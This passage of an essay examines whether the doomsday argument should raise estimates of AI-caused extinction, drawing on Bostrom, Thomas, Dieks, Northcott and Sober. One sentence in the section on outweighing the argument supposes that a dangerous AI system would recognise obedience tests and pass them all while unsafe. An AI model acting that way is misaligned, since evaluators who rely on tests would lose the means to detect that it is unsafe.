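These results all depend on how many people live in late doom, and the evidence about AI does little to determine that number. Reaching a total of 2 trillion people would take about 14,000 more years at the present birth rate, and reaching 200 trillion would take about 1.5 million. Someone who starts at 10% needs a ratio of only 9 to reach even odds, which corresponds to a late-doom total of 1.8 trillion. The required ratio is 99 for someone who starts at 1% and 999 for someone who starts at 0.1%.

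Much larger futures appear in the literature. Geruso and Spears discuss a diagram by the philosopher William MacAskill in which each stick figure represents ten billion future people. Drawn in full, the diagram would have five million figures, enough for a population of ten billion to live on Earth for 500 million years. That is 50 quadrillion people, 250,000 times the total under early doom. With a future that large, the argument would raise a one in a million estimate of early doom to 20%.

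The effect is larger still if survival would lead to space settlement. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a forum post, mentions people who argue for a high p(doom) on the ground that it would be too great a coincidence for us to live just before humanity spreads to the stars. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is that about one in ten billion people would be born before that expansion. That ratio would raise a starting extinction estimate of one in a million to 99.99%. Bostrom reports that Gott used his own version of the argument to put the chance of our colonising the galaxy at about one in a billion.

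So two people could agree about every detail of AI development and still reach very different estimates because one of them believes in interstellar travel. A commenter on the same post correctly pointed out that, even without interstellar travel, we would be unusually early if humanity merely lasted a while longer without a population crash. But the size of the shift still differs enormously between the two cases.

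The dependence is less extreme for someone who spreads their belief over long futures of several sizes. Suppose they assign 10% to early doom, 45% to a total of 2 trillion people and 45% to a total of 200 trillion. Because the formula divides by population, the correct average of the two long futures is the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals), which is about 4 trillion. The ratio is then about 20, and the probability of early doom rises to 69%. Using the ordinary average of 101 trillion would give a ratio of 505 and overstate the probability as 98%.

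Nearly all of the remaining 31% is the probability of the smaller of the long futures. The probability of early doom would stay at 69% if the 200 trillion were replaced with MacAskill's 50 quadrillion or with an infinite number. *The Noonday Argument* points out that Bayesian arguments of this type exclude infinitely large histories, since 1/N goes to zero. Bostrom thinks it unclear what the doomsday argument means if there will be infinitely many humans, because everyone would then be infinitely early.

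The result for such a mixture depends most on the probability of a future that is long but not enormous. If the person lowered the probability of the 2 trillion future from 45% to 5% and added the difference to the 200 trillion future, the final probability of early doom would be 94% instead of 69%. To know how far to raise an estimate of extinction from AI, they would have to estimate how likely humanity is to survive the present dangers and then die out, or dwindle, some fourteen thousand years later.

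## Checking whether the estimate already uses our place in history

The doomsday shift has to start from a probability held before knowing one's birth rank, and nobody estimates p(doom) from that position. When Hubinger put the risk over the next decade above 10%, he was estimating for a decade that began in 2026, drawing on what AI systems could do by then, and assuming that humanity had not yet died out. If his estimate already accounts for the fact that we live before the danger, multiplying by the population ratio counts that fact twice.

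Writers on the argument often describe the starting probability loosely. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, starts with the chances "before you take into account the doomsday argument". Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, recommends the same prior that people who reject the argument would use, based on an assessment of the threats. An ordinary estimate of 10% fits both descriptions, but someone can make that estimate without considering the doomsday argument and still rely on knowing when they live.

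### What a low birth rank rules out

Thomas (2021) makes the objection in a footnote to *Doomsday and objective chance*. The shift toward early doom comes from ruling out positions in human history. In the standard example, 99.9% of the people in late doom have birth ranks above 200 billion, and nobody in early doom does. Someone who had no idea of their rank and then learned that it was no higher than 200 billion would therefore rule out nearly all the positions they might have had in late doom, but none in early doom.

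A person who thinks of early doom as a future AI catastrophe is in a different situation. They know the catastrophe has not happened yet, so they were born before it and have already excluded every birth rank that exists only if humanity survives. Each remaining rank is equally probable in both futures. Thomas concludes that learning the exact rank should not have "much (or any) interesting effect".

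Experience supports this. It would be very odd if someone's p(doom) rose from 10% to 99% after they first read that about 117 billion people have been born.

Mogensen reaches a similar result by a different argument. If you know that somebody fills your place in history in either future, you already know that you come before everyone who exists only in the longer one, so your exact rank adds nothing. But Mogensen also thinks that knowing your place is itself evidence for the shorter future, which SIA then cancels. A defender of the doomsday argument can make a similar reply to Thomas. The figure of 117 billion may add no information, but living before the danger is still evidence, and the footnote does not establish that the 10% takes proper account of it.

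### Running the calculation backwards

Suppose the 10% already takes account of our place in history. The odds of early doom after the shift are then 1 to 9, and dividing by 1,000 gives the odds before it, 1 to 9,000, or a probability of about 0.011%. The person should have believed this probability if they had all the evidence about AI but no idea when they lived. Similarly, an estimate of 1% would have come from 0.001%, and Irving's 50% from 0.1%.

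The table compares the two readings of the 10%. Each row shows what someone ignorant of their birth rank would believe.

| Reading of the 10% | Early doom | Late doom, and I am among the first 200 billion | Late doom, and I was born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held before knowing birth rank | 10% | 0.09% | 89.91% |
| Held after knowing birth rank | 0.011% | 0.10% | 99.89% |

Learning that one was born early rules out the last column. In the first row, this leaves 10% for early doom and 0.09% for the alternative, so the probability of early doom rises to 99%. In the second row, it leaves 0.011% and 0.10%, so the probability of early doom is 10%.

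It is hard to say whether 0.011% is an absurd thing to have believed, because we have no practice at judging what is reasonable before someone knows their rank. In Thomas's example, the two futures contain 100 billion and 100 quadrillion people, and each has a chance of one half. Someone who still gives early doom one half after learning their rank must have started at about one in a million. Thomas admits that this means having been "ridiculously" confident in late doom, but replies that the imagined state was ridiculous too, since a person in it has essentially no information about who or when they are. Thomas also concedes the general worry that such extreme confidence is rarely warranted.

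The low figure seems less strange given that the ignorant person might already be past the danger. For example, a patient due to have an operation that kills one patient in ten might wake from a sedative unable to tell whether it has taken place. She should then think it less than 10% likely that the operation kills her, because she may have already survived it. If a nurse tells her that the operation is tomorrow, she should go back to 10%. The comparison is imperfect because the patient had the estimate before she lost track of the day, whereas people estimating the risk from AI have known which century it is all along.

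Bostrom's *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* contains a closer precedent. He supposes that you know of a million small civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million large ones with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of them, but you don't know which kind. Applied to a 10% estimate that humanity is small, his reasoning has three steps:

1. The evidence about hazards gives 10%.
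2. Most observers live in large civilisations, so the fact that you are human favours humanity's being large, and the 10% falls to 0.011%.
3. You learn that you are among the first 200 billion members of your species, and the probability returns to 10%.

Bostrom accepts that the ordinary estimate is right in this case, so 0.011% can't be absurd in itself. But the second step relies on civilisations that actually exist in known proportions. He thinks merely suspecting that aliens exist, without knowing how many of their species are small, would not weaken the doomsday argument. The dispute over SIA is partly about whether merely possible people can affect the estimate in the same way as real aliens.

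### Dieks's objection

The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks builds a general case on this point in *The Probability of Doom* (2001), where he calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective". The argument's equation correctly relates the probability of doom before we account for our place in history to the probability afterwards, but it doesn't determine either one. Someone confident of the later probability can use the same equation to calculate the earlier one, as in the backward calculation.

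Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, argues that our ordinary estimates already take our place in history into account. Science may give a probability for some event, but we can use it as a prediction only because we know that we live a certain time before the event might occur. Someone who might be living in 2300 can't treat a 10% chance of an asteroid strike in 2150 as a 10% chance of a future strike. If we forgot the date, our beliefs about doom should change drastically, but learning it again would return us to our original estimate, which can come only from experience.

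Dieks applies the same analysis to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes only on Monday if it lands heads, but on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with no memory on Tuesday of having woken before. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, which rises to one half when she learns that it is Monday. "Halfers" begin at one half, and if they update in the usual way, learning that it is Monday raises this to two thirds. Heads corresponds to early doom because it allows fewer awakenings. The thirder ends at the coin's ordinary probability, while the halfer ends above it, just as someone who accepts the doomsday argument raises the probability of early doom. Dieks concludes that thirders should find the argument ineffective and that halfers should expect doom soon, and thinks the halfers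 are wrong.

Bostrom objects that this assumes SIA without saying so. In the notes to an online bibliography, also titled *The Doomsday Argument*, he grants that one can choose the prior so that the final probability comes out normal, but calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of SIA for doing so. The arithmetic supports Bostrom, since weighting the 10% by 200 billion people and the 90% by 200 trillion, as SIA requires, gives odds of exactly 1 to 9,000. Dieks and Bostrom agree on these odds, but Dieks denies that they require SIA. He can answer that they follow from the way we already use ordinary probabilities, so no extra rule about existence has to be added or defended.

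### The defender's reply

A defender of the doomsday argument can accept that everyone with a p(doom) knows what year it is. The defender's objection is that these people never used the year as evidence about how many people will ever live.

None of Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities, for example, depends on how many people would live if humanity survived, so their formula gives the same p(doom) whether that number is 2 trillion or 200 trillion. Yet on SSA, our birth rank favours early doom by a factor of 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. An estimate that took this into account would normally differ between the two cases. The defender concludes that the estimate leaves out birth rank and should still be raised.

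Mr. Simpson, Bostrom's character from the urn example, had the same trouble. He knew that his ball was number 7 but didn't use that fact when he put the odds at fifty-fifty. *The Doomsday Argument* describes how to correct such a person. You divide everything they know into two parts, in this case the evidence about hazards and their birth rank. You work out what it would be rational to believe on the first part alone, then update on the second. If the result differs from what they now believe, they have made a mistake.

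Bostrom used a more everyday version in a mailing-list discussion with the economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Re: Doomsday Example* (1998). If you forgot the hour you were born, you would assign some probability to each possible hour. When you learned it again, you should return to the beliefs you held before. If you don't, you had neglected some effect, and proponents of the doomsday argument claim to have found one.

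Hanson answered that Bostrom had to show a mismatch, since Dieks had already calculated what the amnesiac should believe and found none. Bostrom replied that Dieks's calculation assumes a particular prior, and that only you can say whether you held it. He did not hold it himself and doubted that many others did. Someone who weighted possibilities by their number of observers would be certain, without making any observations, that the universe is infinite, unless an infinite universe is impossible, whereas most people have thought the question open.

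Both sides use forgetting and relearning our place in history as a test. Dieks keeps our present estimate fixed and adjusts the one we would make after forgetting, so that the two agree, while Bostrom's defender does the reverse.

### What would decide between them

The defender needs to describe a situation that meets three conditions given in *The Doomsday Argument*. The person in it must not know their birth rank. Learning their rank must bring them back to what they know today. And they must now think that in that situation it would be rational to hold the probabilities the argument assumes, both for the hazards and for each possible rank. Bostrom says it is unclear whether any situation meets all three conditions.

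He tries one and rejects it. Suppose scientists report that humanity is one of a million similar intelligent species. You would no longer know your position among all observers, so you might seem to have lost your rank. If the scientists then found that humans were alone, you would recover it, and the shift would follow. But you knew your rank among *humans* throughout. If the species came one after another, you could divide your belief among being about the 60 billionth observer, the 120 billionth, the 180 billionth and so on, using Bostrom's figure of 60 billion for the human rank. Learning that humans were alone would then give you no information about how many of them there will be.

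For AI, a better attempt might be to imagine a reader in a windowless room with a complete archive of the world up to December 2026. The reader doesn't know whether they were born in 1990 or the year 30,000. They can study every argument about AI risk, but the archive stops before anyone finds out what happened. What probability should they give to AI having killed everyone soon afterwards?

If they accept SSA and answer 10%, they must raise their estimate to 99% when they learn that it is still 2026. If they answer 0.011%, they must raise it to 10%. More research on AI would not help them choose between these two starting answers, because they already have all the research in the room.

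Thomas gives a reason to distrust the answer of 10%, which many people will want to give because the same evidence supports 10% today. We often judge how likely something is by imagining an impartial spectator, such as an angel in heaven who has not yet looked to see how the universe is going. But the angel knows where he is, so a judgement made this way does not tell us what to believe without knowing our own location. Likewise, someone who imagines reading the archive may assume without noticing that they are reading it in 2026, with the danger still ahead. The doomsday argument works if "10% likely" means likely to someone who has no idea when they live, but not if it means likely to someone who assumes they live in 2026. Thomas doubts that we can judge well what is likely without knowing when we live.

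In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz describes a case that helps people check whether double counting is really their objection. We have built a device that will destroy all humans if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will otherwise ensure that we survive among the planets for millions of years. Nobody has measured the digit. A probability of one half that it is even seems right, and this estimate does not appear to use our place in history, since the digit is the same in every century. The doomsday argument nevertheless makes it almost certain that the digit is even. Anyone who finds this unreasonable probably objects to SSA itself, and would reject the shift even for an estimate that clearly does not use the date.

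Double counting is a serious objection to the friend's advice to the person with the 10% estimate. The friend wants to multiply that 10%, which describes what lies ahead of someone in 2026. The formula requires the estimate the person would give in the archive room, which they have probably never thought about. The shift could still be right, but the friend has to argue for a starting number and can't simply use the 10%. If someone accepts SSA and, after thinking it over, would still say 10% in the room, Thomas's footnote gives them no reason to reject the shift.

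### Other ways to count the same thing twice

Even someone who should adjust their estimate for the doomsday argument should do so only once. In another message in the exchange, Bostrom quotes Hanson's remark that double counting is impossible if one rigorously derives the final probabilities from priors. That is true of a complete model that uses each piece of evidence once. But people usually build a p(doom) from other people's estimates, some of which may already include doomsday reasoning.

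A base rate can already use our place in history. Olum reports that Gott used humanity's age of about 200,000 years to infer, with 95% confidence, that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The same rule gives a chance of about 0.05% that humanity ends within a century. This is not a neutral background rate, because Gott's rule assumes that we observe humanity at a random moment in its history. Applying the standard ratio of 1,000 would raise the estimate to 33%, but it would use that assumption twice.

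The size of an estimate does not show how it was derived. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first failure after n successes as 1 ÷ (n + 2), so 2,000 centuries of survival also give a risk of 0.05% for the next century. This calculation uses the long record as evidence that the hazards have been small, and it contains no earlier doomsday adjustment to remove. To find such an adjustment, a reader can check the derivation for a step that treats our position in history as random. Published extinction risks derived from birth rank also include this step.

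Pooled forecasts can hide the same problem. Suppose ten forecasters all put the risk at 5% on the evidence about AI, and four of them then apply a doomsday shift with a ratio of 10, which takes them to 34%. The average of the ten is now 17%. A reader who applies the same shift to that average gets 67%, when the correct result from a 5% starting point is 34%. The median is still 5% here, but it would also be too high if most of the forecasters had applied the shift. It is safer to ask each forecaster for an estimate that leaves out the doomsday argument. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* mentions people who cite our early position in history as a reason for a high p(doom), so some estimates may already include the argument.

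Two arguments may also share the premise that we are typical. A commenter on *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* gives the example of a shop that hands out numbered tickets and gets busier through the day. Drawing a low number suggests that the shop closes early, because most customers of a shop open around the clock would draw high numbers. Finding the shop quiet also suggests that it closes early. But both may happen because you arrived soon after opening, and the commenter warns against updating fully on each.

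Mogensen's second doomsday argument raises this problem for extinction. It starts from our apparent importance. If we live in a uniquely dangerous period, we can affect whether humanity has a future, and few later people could matter as much. In the simplified example, 10 billion people live during the dangerous period. They make up 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, and 0.01% if it is 100 trillion, so being among them favours the short future by a factor of 1,000.

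Birth rank gives the same factor in that example. Someone who began at 0.1% and used one of the arguments would reach 50%, and treating the other as an independent clue would raise that to 99.9%. The second step is a mistake, because everyone in the dangerous period is also among the first 100 billion people. Mogensen thinks that importance still counts once we have allowed for our location, and warns that using SIA to cancel both shifts would be double counting. But in the simplified example, one in ten of the first 100 billion people is that important whether humanity ends soon or not, so someone who knows they belong to this group learns nothing more about the future from being important. The second fact in any such pair adds evidence only if, once the first is known, it is still more probable in one future than in the other.

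Someone who wants to resist the shift can also double-count evidence. Suppose they would have put early doom at 50% without the results of AI safety research, and those results favour survival by nine to one, which brings their estimate to 10%. A doomsday shift with a ratio of 10 raises it to 53%. They then object that safety research is going well, apply the same nine to one again, and end at 11%. The safety results appear to cancel the doomsday shift only because they were counted twice.

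The person can check for this by setting aside the safety results and seeing whether the 10% changes. If it does, the estimate already accounts for them. A result published after they settled on 10% may still move the estimate in either direction. The same rule applies to the friend, who can't support the higher figure by citing the race between companies if that race was one of the reasons for the 10%.

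Before applying a doomsday shift to an AI estimate, a person can go through these checks:

- Decide what you would believe with all the evidence about AI but no idea when you lived. Use that number as the prior, even if it is far from your p(doom).
- Divide the odds of your present estimate by the population ratio. If you can accept the result as your belief in that state of ignorance, leave the present estimate alone.
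- Trace base rates and pooled forecasts to their sources, and take out any doomsday adjustment.
- Combine arguments from our typicality only after checking what the second adds to the first.
- After the shift, update only on hazard evidence that was not already in the estimate.

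## Whether evidence about a specific hazard overrides the argument

Someone might go through those checks and find that they would put the probability of near-term extinction from AI at 10% if they didn't know when they lived. The doomsday argument then raises it to 99%. A common reaction is that evidence about AI should count for more than an abstract argument about birth order. This could mean that the evidence is strong enough to outweigh birth rank when both go into Bayes' rule, or that good evidence about a hazard settles its probability by itself, so birth rank should be left out of the calculation.

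Evidence about a specific hazard can override the doomsday argument by outweighing it or by replacing it. To outweigh the argument, the evidence must favour survival, and it must be stronger when the ratio between the total number of people who will ever live if humanity survives and the total if it goes extinct soon is larger. If the evidence replaces the argument, this ratio makes no difference, and the evidence doesn't have to favour survival.

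### Outweighing a factor of 1,000

After the shift, the odds of early doom are 1,000 to 9. To bring them back to 1 to 9, the person needs new evidence that is 1,000 times as probable if humanity has a long future as it is if humanity dies out early. With a population ratio of a million, the evidence would have to be a million times as probable.

Ten independent results would be enough if each were twice as probable if humanity survives as if it doesn't, because together they would favour survival by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Independent results are hard to get with AI. If a dangerous system would recognise tests of whether it obeys its developers and behave well in all of them, it would pass a thousand such tests as reliably as a safe system, and the passes would be no evidence of safety. Passing one test that safe systems always pass and dangerous ones pass only once in a thousand tries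 would be far stronger evidence.

Evidence can also make early doom so improbable initially that multiplying its odds by 1,000 hardly matters. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober gives the example of hearing noises in the attic and supposing that gremlins are bowling there. The hypothesis predicts the noises perfectly, yet few people would believe it. Likewise, a hazard with a starting probability of one in a billion ends at about one in a million, which most people would still ignore. Estimates of extinction from AI that run from 1% to 50% are far too high for this reasoning to apply.

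### Northcott's asteroid

Robert Northcott argues that evidence about a specific hazard replaces the doomsday argument. In his example, astronomers discover a large asteroid and calculate a probability of 0.5 that it will hit Earth in a few days. The uncertainty comes only from imprecise measurement of its path, and no expert disputes the figure. A collision would certainly kill everyone, and nobody can prevent it.

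The obvious answer is that humanity has a 0.5 probability of ending within days, plus a tiny amount for other causes. Whatever we believed last week about extinction in those few days no longer matters. Northcott calls this *trumping*, meaning that the evidence about the hazard replaces the doomsday argument's estimate and isn't averaged with it. If a few more hours of observation raise the figure to 0.75, that replaces the 0.5. He thinks the new evidence should override a correction based on birth rank just as it overrides the earlier observations.

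Suppose that another asteroid has a 0.5 probability of hitting Mars, where a collision would hardly affect us. The doomsday argument changes the probability for Earth, because the number of future people depends on whether the asteroid hits, but it does not change the probability for Mars. Anyone who follows the argument must therefore give different probabilities to two collisions for which the physical evidence is the same.

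Northcott's last case replaces the asteroid with a single quantum event that comes out Up or Down, each with probability 0.5. Up destroys the Earth and Down spares it. That probability follows directly from well-confirmed physical law, and he concludes that using any other amounts to believing in miracles.

The dilemma is that the argument either contradicts good science or changes nothing. To see how it could change nothing, suppose it gives doom in the next few days a very low prior, say 0.001. Then the asteroid appears. It may hit, in which case doom is certain, or it may miss, in which case the old 0.001 still applies:

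0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005

This agrees with the astronomers only because the doomsday argument has contributed almost nothing. The argument was supposed to be interesting because it revises what the ordinary evidence supports.

Real estimates of extinction risk are much vaguer than the 0.5 in the asteroid example, but Northcott doesn't think their vagueness justifies overriding them. An estimate of a coin's bias from 10 tosses is less certain than one from 100, yet it would be just as irrational to depart from what the 10 tosses indicate. He challenges defenders of the doomsday argument to say where, between the precise asteroid estimate and a vague forecast of humanity's whole future, it becomes reasonable to overrule the best empirical prediction.

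### Which way birth rank pushes

In all these cases, Northcott takes the doomsday argument to lower the probability of immediate doom, whereas Leslie's version raises it. Sober points out the implication that our birth rank is more likely the sooner doomsday comes.

Northcott grants in a footnote that the argument makes the present number of humans the single most probable total, but he points out that the average of all the possible totals is much larger, and infers that the argument doesn't favour doom now. This treats the argument as a standalone forecast, as Gott's version does. Gott's rule gives a chance of roughly 1 in 24 million that we die out within three days, which makes 0.5 look far too high.

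Leslie's version doesn't produce a forecast by itself. Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that it always moves belief towards an earlier end, whereas Gott's can make a pessimist more hopeful. They also report that Gott accepts that specific evidence can override his argument. He says that if you know a radioactive particle's rate of decay, you can't learn anything from its age about how long it will last, and he offers his rule only where such information is missing.

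Applying Leslie's version of the argument to the asteroid shows how large the difference is. If the asteroid hits, about 118 billion people will have lived. If a miss would bring the total to 200 trillion, about 1,700 times as many, the probability of a hit rises from 50% to 99.9%. If a miss would instead leave humanity with a 10% chance of ending at 200 billion and a 90% chance of reaching 200 trillion, the probability of a hit rises to 94%.

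Trumping still applies after this correction, and the examples become more striking. A follower of SSA must now be nearly certain that the asteroid will hit Earth, while giving even odds of a hit on Mars, and nearly certain that a fair quantum event will come out Up. But the calculation that ended at 0.5005 no longer helps the defender, because it held the probability of a hit at 0.5, which SSA changes. Leslie's argument can fall on the harmless side of the dilemma only if something stops birth rank from affecting that 0.5.

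The charge about miracles is too strong, whichever result someone expects. Someone who expects Up can agree that the laws of physics are correct and that Up had a probability of 0.5, since events with that probability happen all the time. The claim that needs defending is that birth rank gives a reason to expect one result over the other.

### Averaging two estimates

Northcott also considers what happens if we combine the astronomers' figure with the doomsday argument's. He uses *inverse-variance weighting*, a standard way for statisticians to pool studies. Each estimate counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, so a precise estimate counts for more than a vague one. With means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

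combined estimate = (m₁ ÷ s₁² + m₂ ÷ s₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ s₁² + 1 ÷ s₂²)

Northcott gives the astronomers' estimate a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.001. If the doomsday estimate has a mean of 0.001 and the same standard deviation, the combined estimate is halfway between them, at about 0.25. If the doomsday estimate's standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the astronomers' estimate gets 10,000 times as much weight and the result is 0.49995. Northcott finds the larger standard deviation more realistic, because the argument's absolute predictions depend on disputed matters such as who counts as an observer and how the population will grow.

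Northcott doesn't recommend believing either result, since he thinks the right answer for the asteroid is 0.5 whatever the variances are. The weighting matters to him because he allows defenders one escape, which is to use the doomsday argument to set beliefs before considering any empirical evidence. This reverses the order used by Leslie, who surveys the hazards first. Northcott admits that the order doesn't change the numbers, but he thinks it matters philosophically, because it is normal to choose a prior on abstract grounds but not to correct a finished empirical estimate on them.

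This escape works only if the empirical probability is uncertain and the argument's effect on it hasn't been outweighed by what we have since learned about subjects such as evolution, mass extinctions and supervolcanoes. Northcott suspects that this evidence outweighed it long ago, though he grants that this would be hard to prove.

Inverse-variance weighting is the wrong way to combine birth rank with evidence about the asteroid. It suits independent estimates of the same quantity. If a coin came up heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and in 8 of another 10, the longer series should count for more in estimating its bias. Birth rank is not another estimate of the asteroid's chance of hitting. It enters Leslie's version as a likelihood, and Bayes' rule applies a likelihood in the same way however precisely the starting odds are known.

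For example, suppose millions of tosses have shown that a coin is fair. Someone tosses it again and covers it, and a witness who is right 99% of the time reports heads. You should be 99% confident of heads. Weighting by variance would leave you near 50%, because you know the coin's chance of heads so precisely, but the witness was reporting the result of one toss, not estimating that chance.

A precisely known probability of 0.5 is also not strong evidence, since it favours neither outcome. Strong evidence would be tracking data that were a million times as probable on a miss as on a hit. Someone who started from even odds and applied both these data and Leslie's factor of 1,700 would put the probability of a hit at about 0.17%, so the evidence would outweigh the argument in the ordinary way.

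The same point weakens Northcott's suspicion about the escape. Even a vast amount of evidence barely changes a factor of 1,000 if it fits early and late doom about equally well. Many observations can make an estimate very stable without making it favour survival.

So his arithmetic doesn't show that hazard evidence overrides Leslie's version. His examples still have force, because birth rank doesn't seem much like testimony from someone who has seen the coin.

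### When a known chance fixes belief

The philosopher David Lewis gave the name *Principal Principle* to the idea that you should match your confidence in an event to its known *objective chance*, the probability set by the physical situation. If you know that a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident that it will land heads. Lewis made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as having seen the coin land.

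Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, treats birth rank as an instance of this exception. In his example, Joe has discovered that he is the only observer so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from zero to nine, each with a 10% chance. If the digit is zero, no one else will ever exist. Any other digit will trigger a machine that makes ten thousand clones of him. Under SSA, Joe should be 99.9% confident of a zero, because he would be unlikely to be the first person if there were going to be 10,001.

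Bostrom argues that Joe can accept both this and the physics. An objective chance summarises facts that are the same for everyone, not who you are or when you live. Joe also has this information about himself, so his confidence may differ from the chance. Bostrom describes the Principal Principle as "trumped" in such cases, while Northcott uses the same word for the opposite result.

Thomas's version of the Principal Principle leaves no room for this exception. Let E be a description of the set-up and H a possible outcome, both in terms that mean the same whoever uses them. Let "I am G" be information that picks out exactly one person and time in every possible world that fits E. Then

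confidence in H, given E, the known chances and "I am G" = chance of H given E

You match your confidence to the known chance once you know where you are. Evidence about the outcome itself goes into E. Someone who has seen heads uses the chance of heads *given heads*, which is 1, so the case that led Lewis to make an exception no longer needs one. Birth rank goes into "I am G", and information of that kind never moves confidence away from the chance.

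Thomas includes knowledge of one's location because people who use known chances ordinarily have it. Lewis applied his principle to everyday coin tosses, and people who toss coins know who they are and roughly when they live. A principle limited to people who lacked this knowledge would almost never apply.

In Thomas's example, early and late doom each have a chance of one half, and SSA multiplies the odds of early doom by a million. Under Thomas's principle, the probability of early doom stays at one half, because you can use the chance only once you know your rank.

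Thomas reaches the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty in the same way. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, there is one possible awakening for each result of the toss, so heads and tails are equally probable. Suppose she instead learned that either the coin landed heads and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday. There would again be one possible awakening for each result, so the two would be equally probable. Before she learns anything, the three possible awakenings must therefore be equally probable, which makes the probability of heads one third. Thomas does not have to assume separately that existing is evidence for more observers.

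Bostrom (1996) had earlier described an experiment that supports the same treatment of chance. Three buildings have 100 sleeping people each, and a fourth has three people, on its lowest floors. A fair die picks one building, and everyone in it wakes up in a windowless room. You wake and then learn that you are on the second floor. Applying the doomsday argument to your low floor, in place of a low birth rank, gives only an 8% probability that you are in a 100-person building. Bostrom calls this "a loser's odds" and says that the real probability is 75%, the chance that the die gave. Over many runs, people on the second floor who bet at 8% would lose money.

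Leslie accepted this for repeated runs, but not for an experiment that happens only once, when the people in the other buildings correspond to merely possible people. This exception is the main way to resist the betting argument, since human history happens only once. Oddly, though, it implies that the right degree of confidence about a die roll depends on whether someone is going to roll the die again.

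### What defenders of SSA accept, and what Thomas does

Bostrom acknowledges that SSA has strange consequences. He imagines Adam and Eve as the first two humans, certain that they will have billions of descendants if Eve becomes pregnant. Based on ordinary evidence, the chance of pregnancy is one half. A serpent tells them that it is less than one in a billion, because a pregnancy would make them astonishingly early among all humans who ever live. The serpent's reasoning is sound given SSA.

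In another version, Adam is too lazy to hunt. The chance that a wounded deer will limp past their cave is one in ten thousand, and he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless one does. Adam can then wait, confident that the deer will come.

Bostrom defends SSA by arguing that it gives Adam no power over deer. It makes Adam's expectation reasonable, but if he tried the trick, almost certainly no deer would come. Some users of any probability rule will reach wrong conclusions, and the first two humans are very unusual users. Bostrom compares them with prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. Each prisoner should guess that his cell is blue, and the ten in red cells will be wrong only through bad luck.

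This reply addresses the worry about magic better than it addresses Northcott's argument. Like Adam, the people who face the asteroid are waiting on an event with an ordinary chance of happening, and a huge population may follow depending on the outcome. If SSA would mislead Adam about the deer, they have reason to suspect that it is misleading them about the asteroid. A defender can reply that Adam is an unusual user of SSA only because so many people came after him, and that nobody yet knows whether so many will come after us. Bostrom calls the results "deeply counterintuitive" and suggests looking for a version of SSA that avoids them, even though this might remove the basis of the doomsday argument.

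Thomas's principle has an awkward consequence of its own. The universe may be so large that it contains near-duplicates of you and your surroundings. Suppose the late-doom world in the example consists of a million widely separated copies of the early-doom population. You couldn't tell from anything you observed which copy you were, so you would not be fully located. Under the principle, you should then be extremely confident of late doom, even though you know its chance is one half. Thomas accepts this, and adds that the odds of an ordinary coin toss stay the same because the result doesn't affect how many duplicates you have.

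Thomas has the better case when the chance is known. Bostrom's view requires location to be irrelevant for the asteroid heading to Mars but decisive for the one heading to Earth, though an observer knows both paths equally well. Leslie's doubts about an undetermined future would weaken the shift for the quantum event but not for the asteroid, whose path is already settled. Thomas's account can treat the quantum event and the asteroid alike, because it gives a coin a one-half chance of heads relative to an ordinary description of the toss, even if exact physics determines the result.

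### Sober's test

Sober rejects an earlier step in Leslie's version of the argument, which treats the time of your birth as a random draw. He says this assumption is an empirical claim that needs evidence. Leslie had defended urn models with the example of two drivers who drive equally often in the same city, one with twenty accidents and the other with none. An urn containing their two names helps to show that luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Sober agrees, but points out that the urn represents each driver's real tendency to crash, whereas nothing has a tendency to assign people at random to places in human history.

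Sober also proposes a test of Leslie's assumption. He joined a coin collectors' association as a child, an orchestra as a teenager, a sailing club when he moved to Wisconsin, and later the American Philosophical Association. If all four began at the same time and still exist, then according to Sober the assumption predicts that those he joined earlier will tend to close earlier. There is no such tendency in general, so he concludes that the evidence counts against the assumption.

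But the assumption doesn't predict this. Suppose two clubs are both 100 years old, and you joined one in its 40th year and the other in its 60th. If a club will last 200 years, the probability that a random draw picks any particular year of joining is 1 in 200. If it will last 1,000 years, the probability is 1 in 1,000. The draw favors the shorter life by a factor of five for both clubs, so the assumption predicts no difference between them. Once we know that both clubs still exist, the exact date of joining doesn't affect our estimate of how long they will last, just as an exact birth rank doesn't affect the estimate for humanity.

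A better test would use records of how much longer century-old clubs last. Applying the doomsday shift to those records would predict earlier closures than the records show, with no reason to expect the prediction to be right. That supports Sober's advice to look for data, but only for things that exist in large numbers. Defenders of the argument already agree that it can fail where many cases are known, but humanity is the only known case of its kind.

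Monton and Kierland object that we can't always follow the advice to rely on data about lifespans. Suppose you are in a park full of geysers you know nothing about, and signs say that one has been shooting for ten minutes and its neighbour for years. It would be much more surprising to see the older one stop in front of you. Their reply defends Gott's rule, not Leslie's, but it shows that we sometimes have to reason from our position in time before we have any data on lifespans. Sober's point that nothing assigns birth times at random still stands, but defenders of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) never claimed that anything does.

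### How far AI resembles the asteroid

The 0.5 probability in the asteroid example comes from orbital mechanics and known measurement errors, and any competent astronomer would calculate the same figure from the same observations. No p(doom) comes from a calculation like this. Hubinger, Irving and the Metaculus forecasters differ because they disagree about which models of AI development are right, not because they measure the same thing with different precision.

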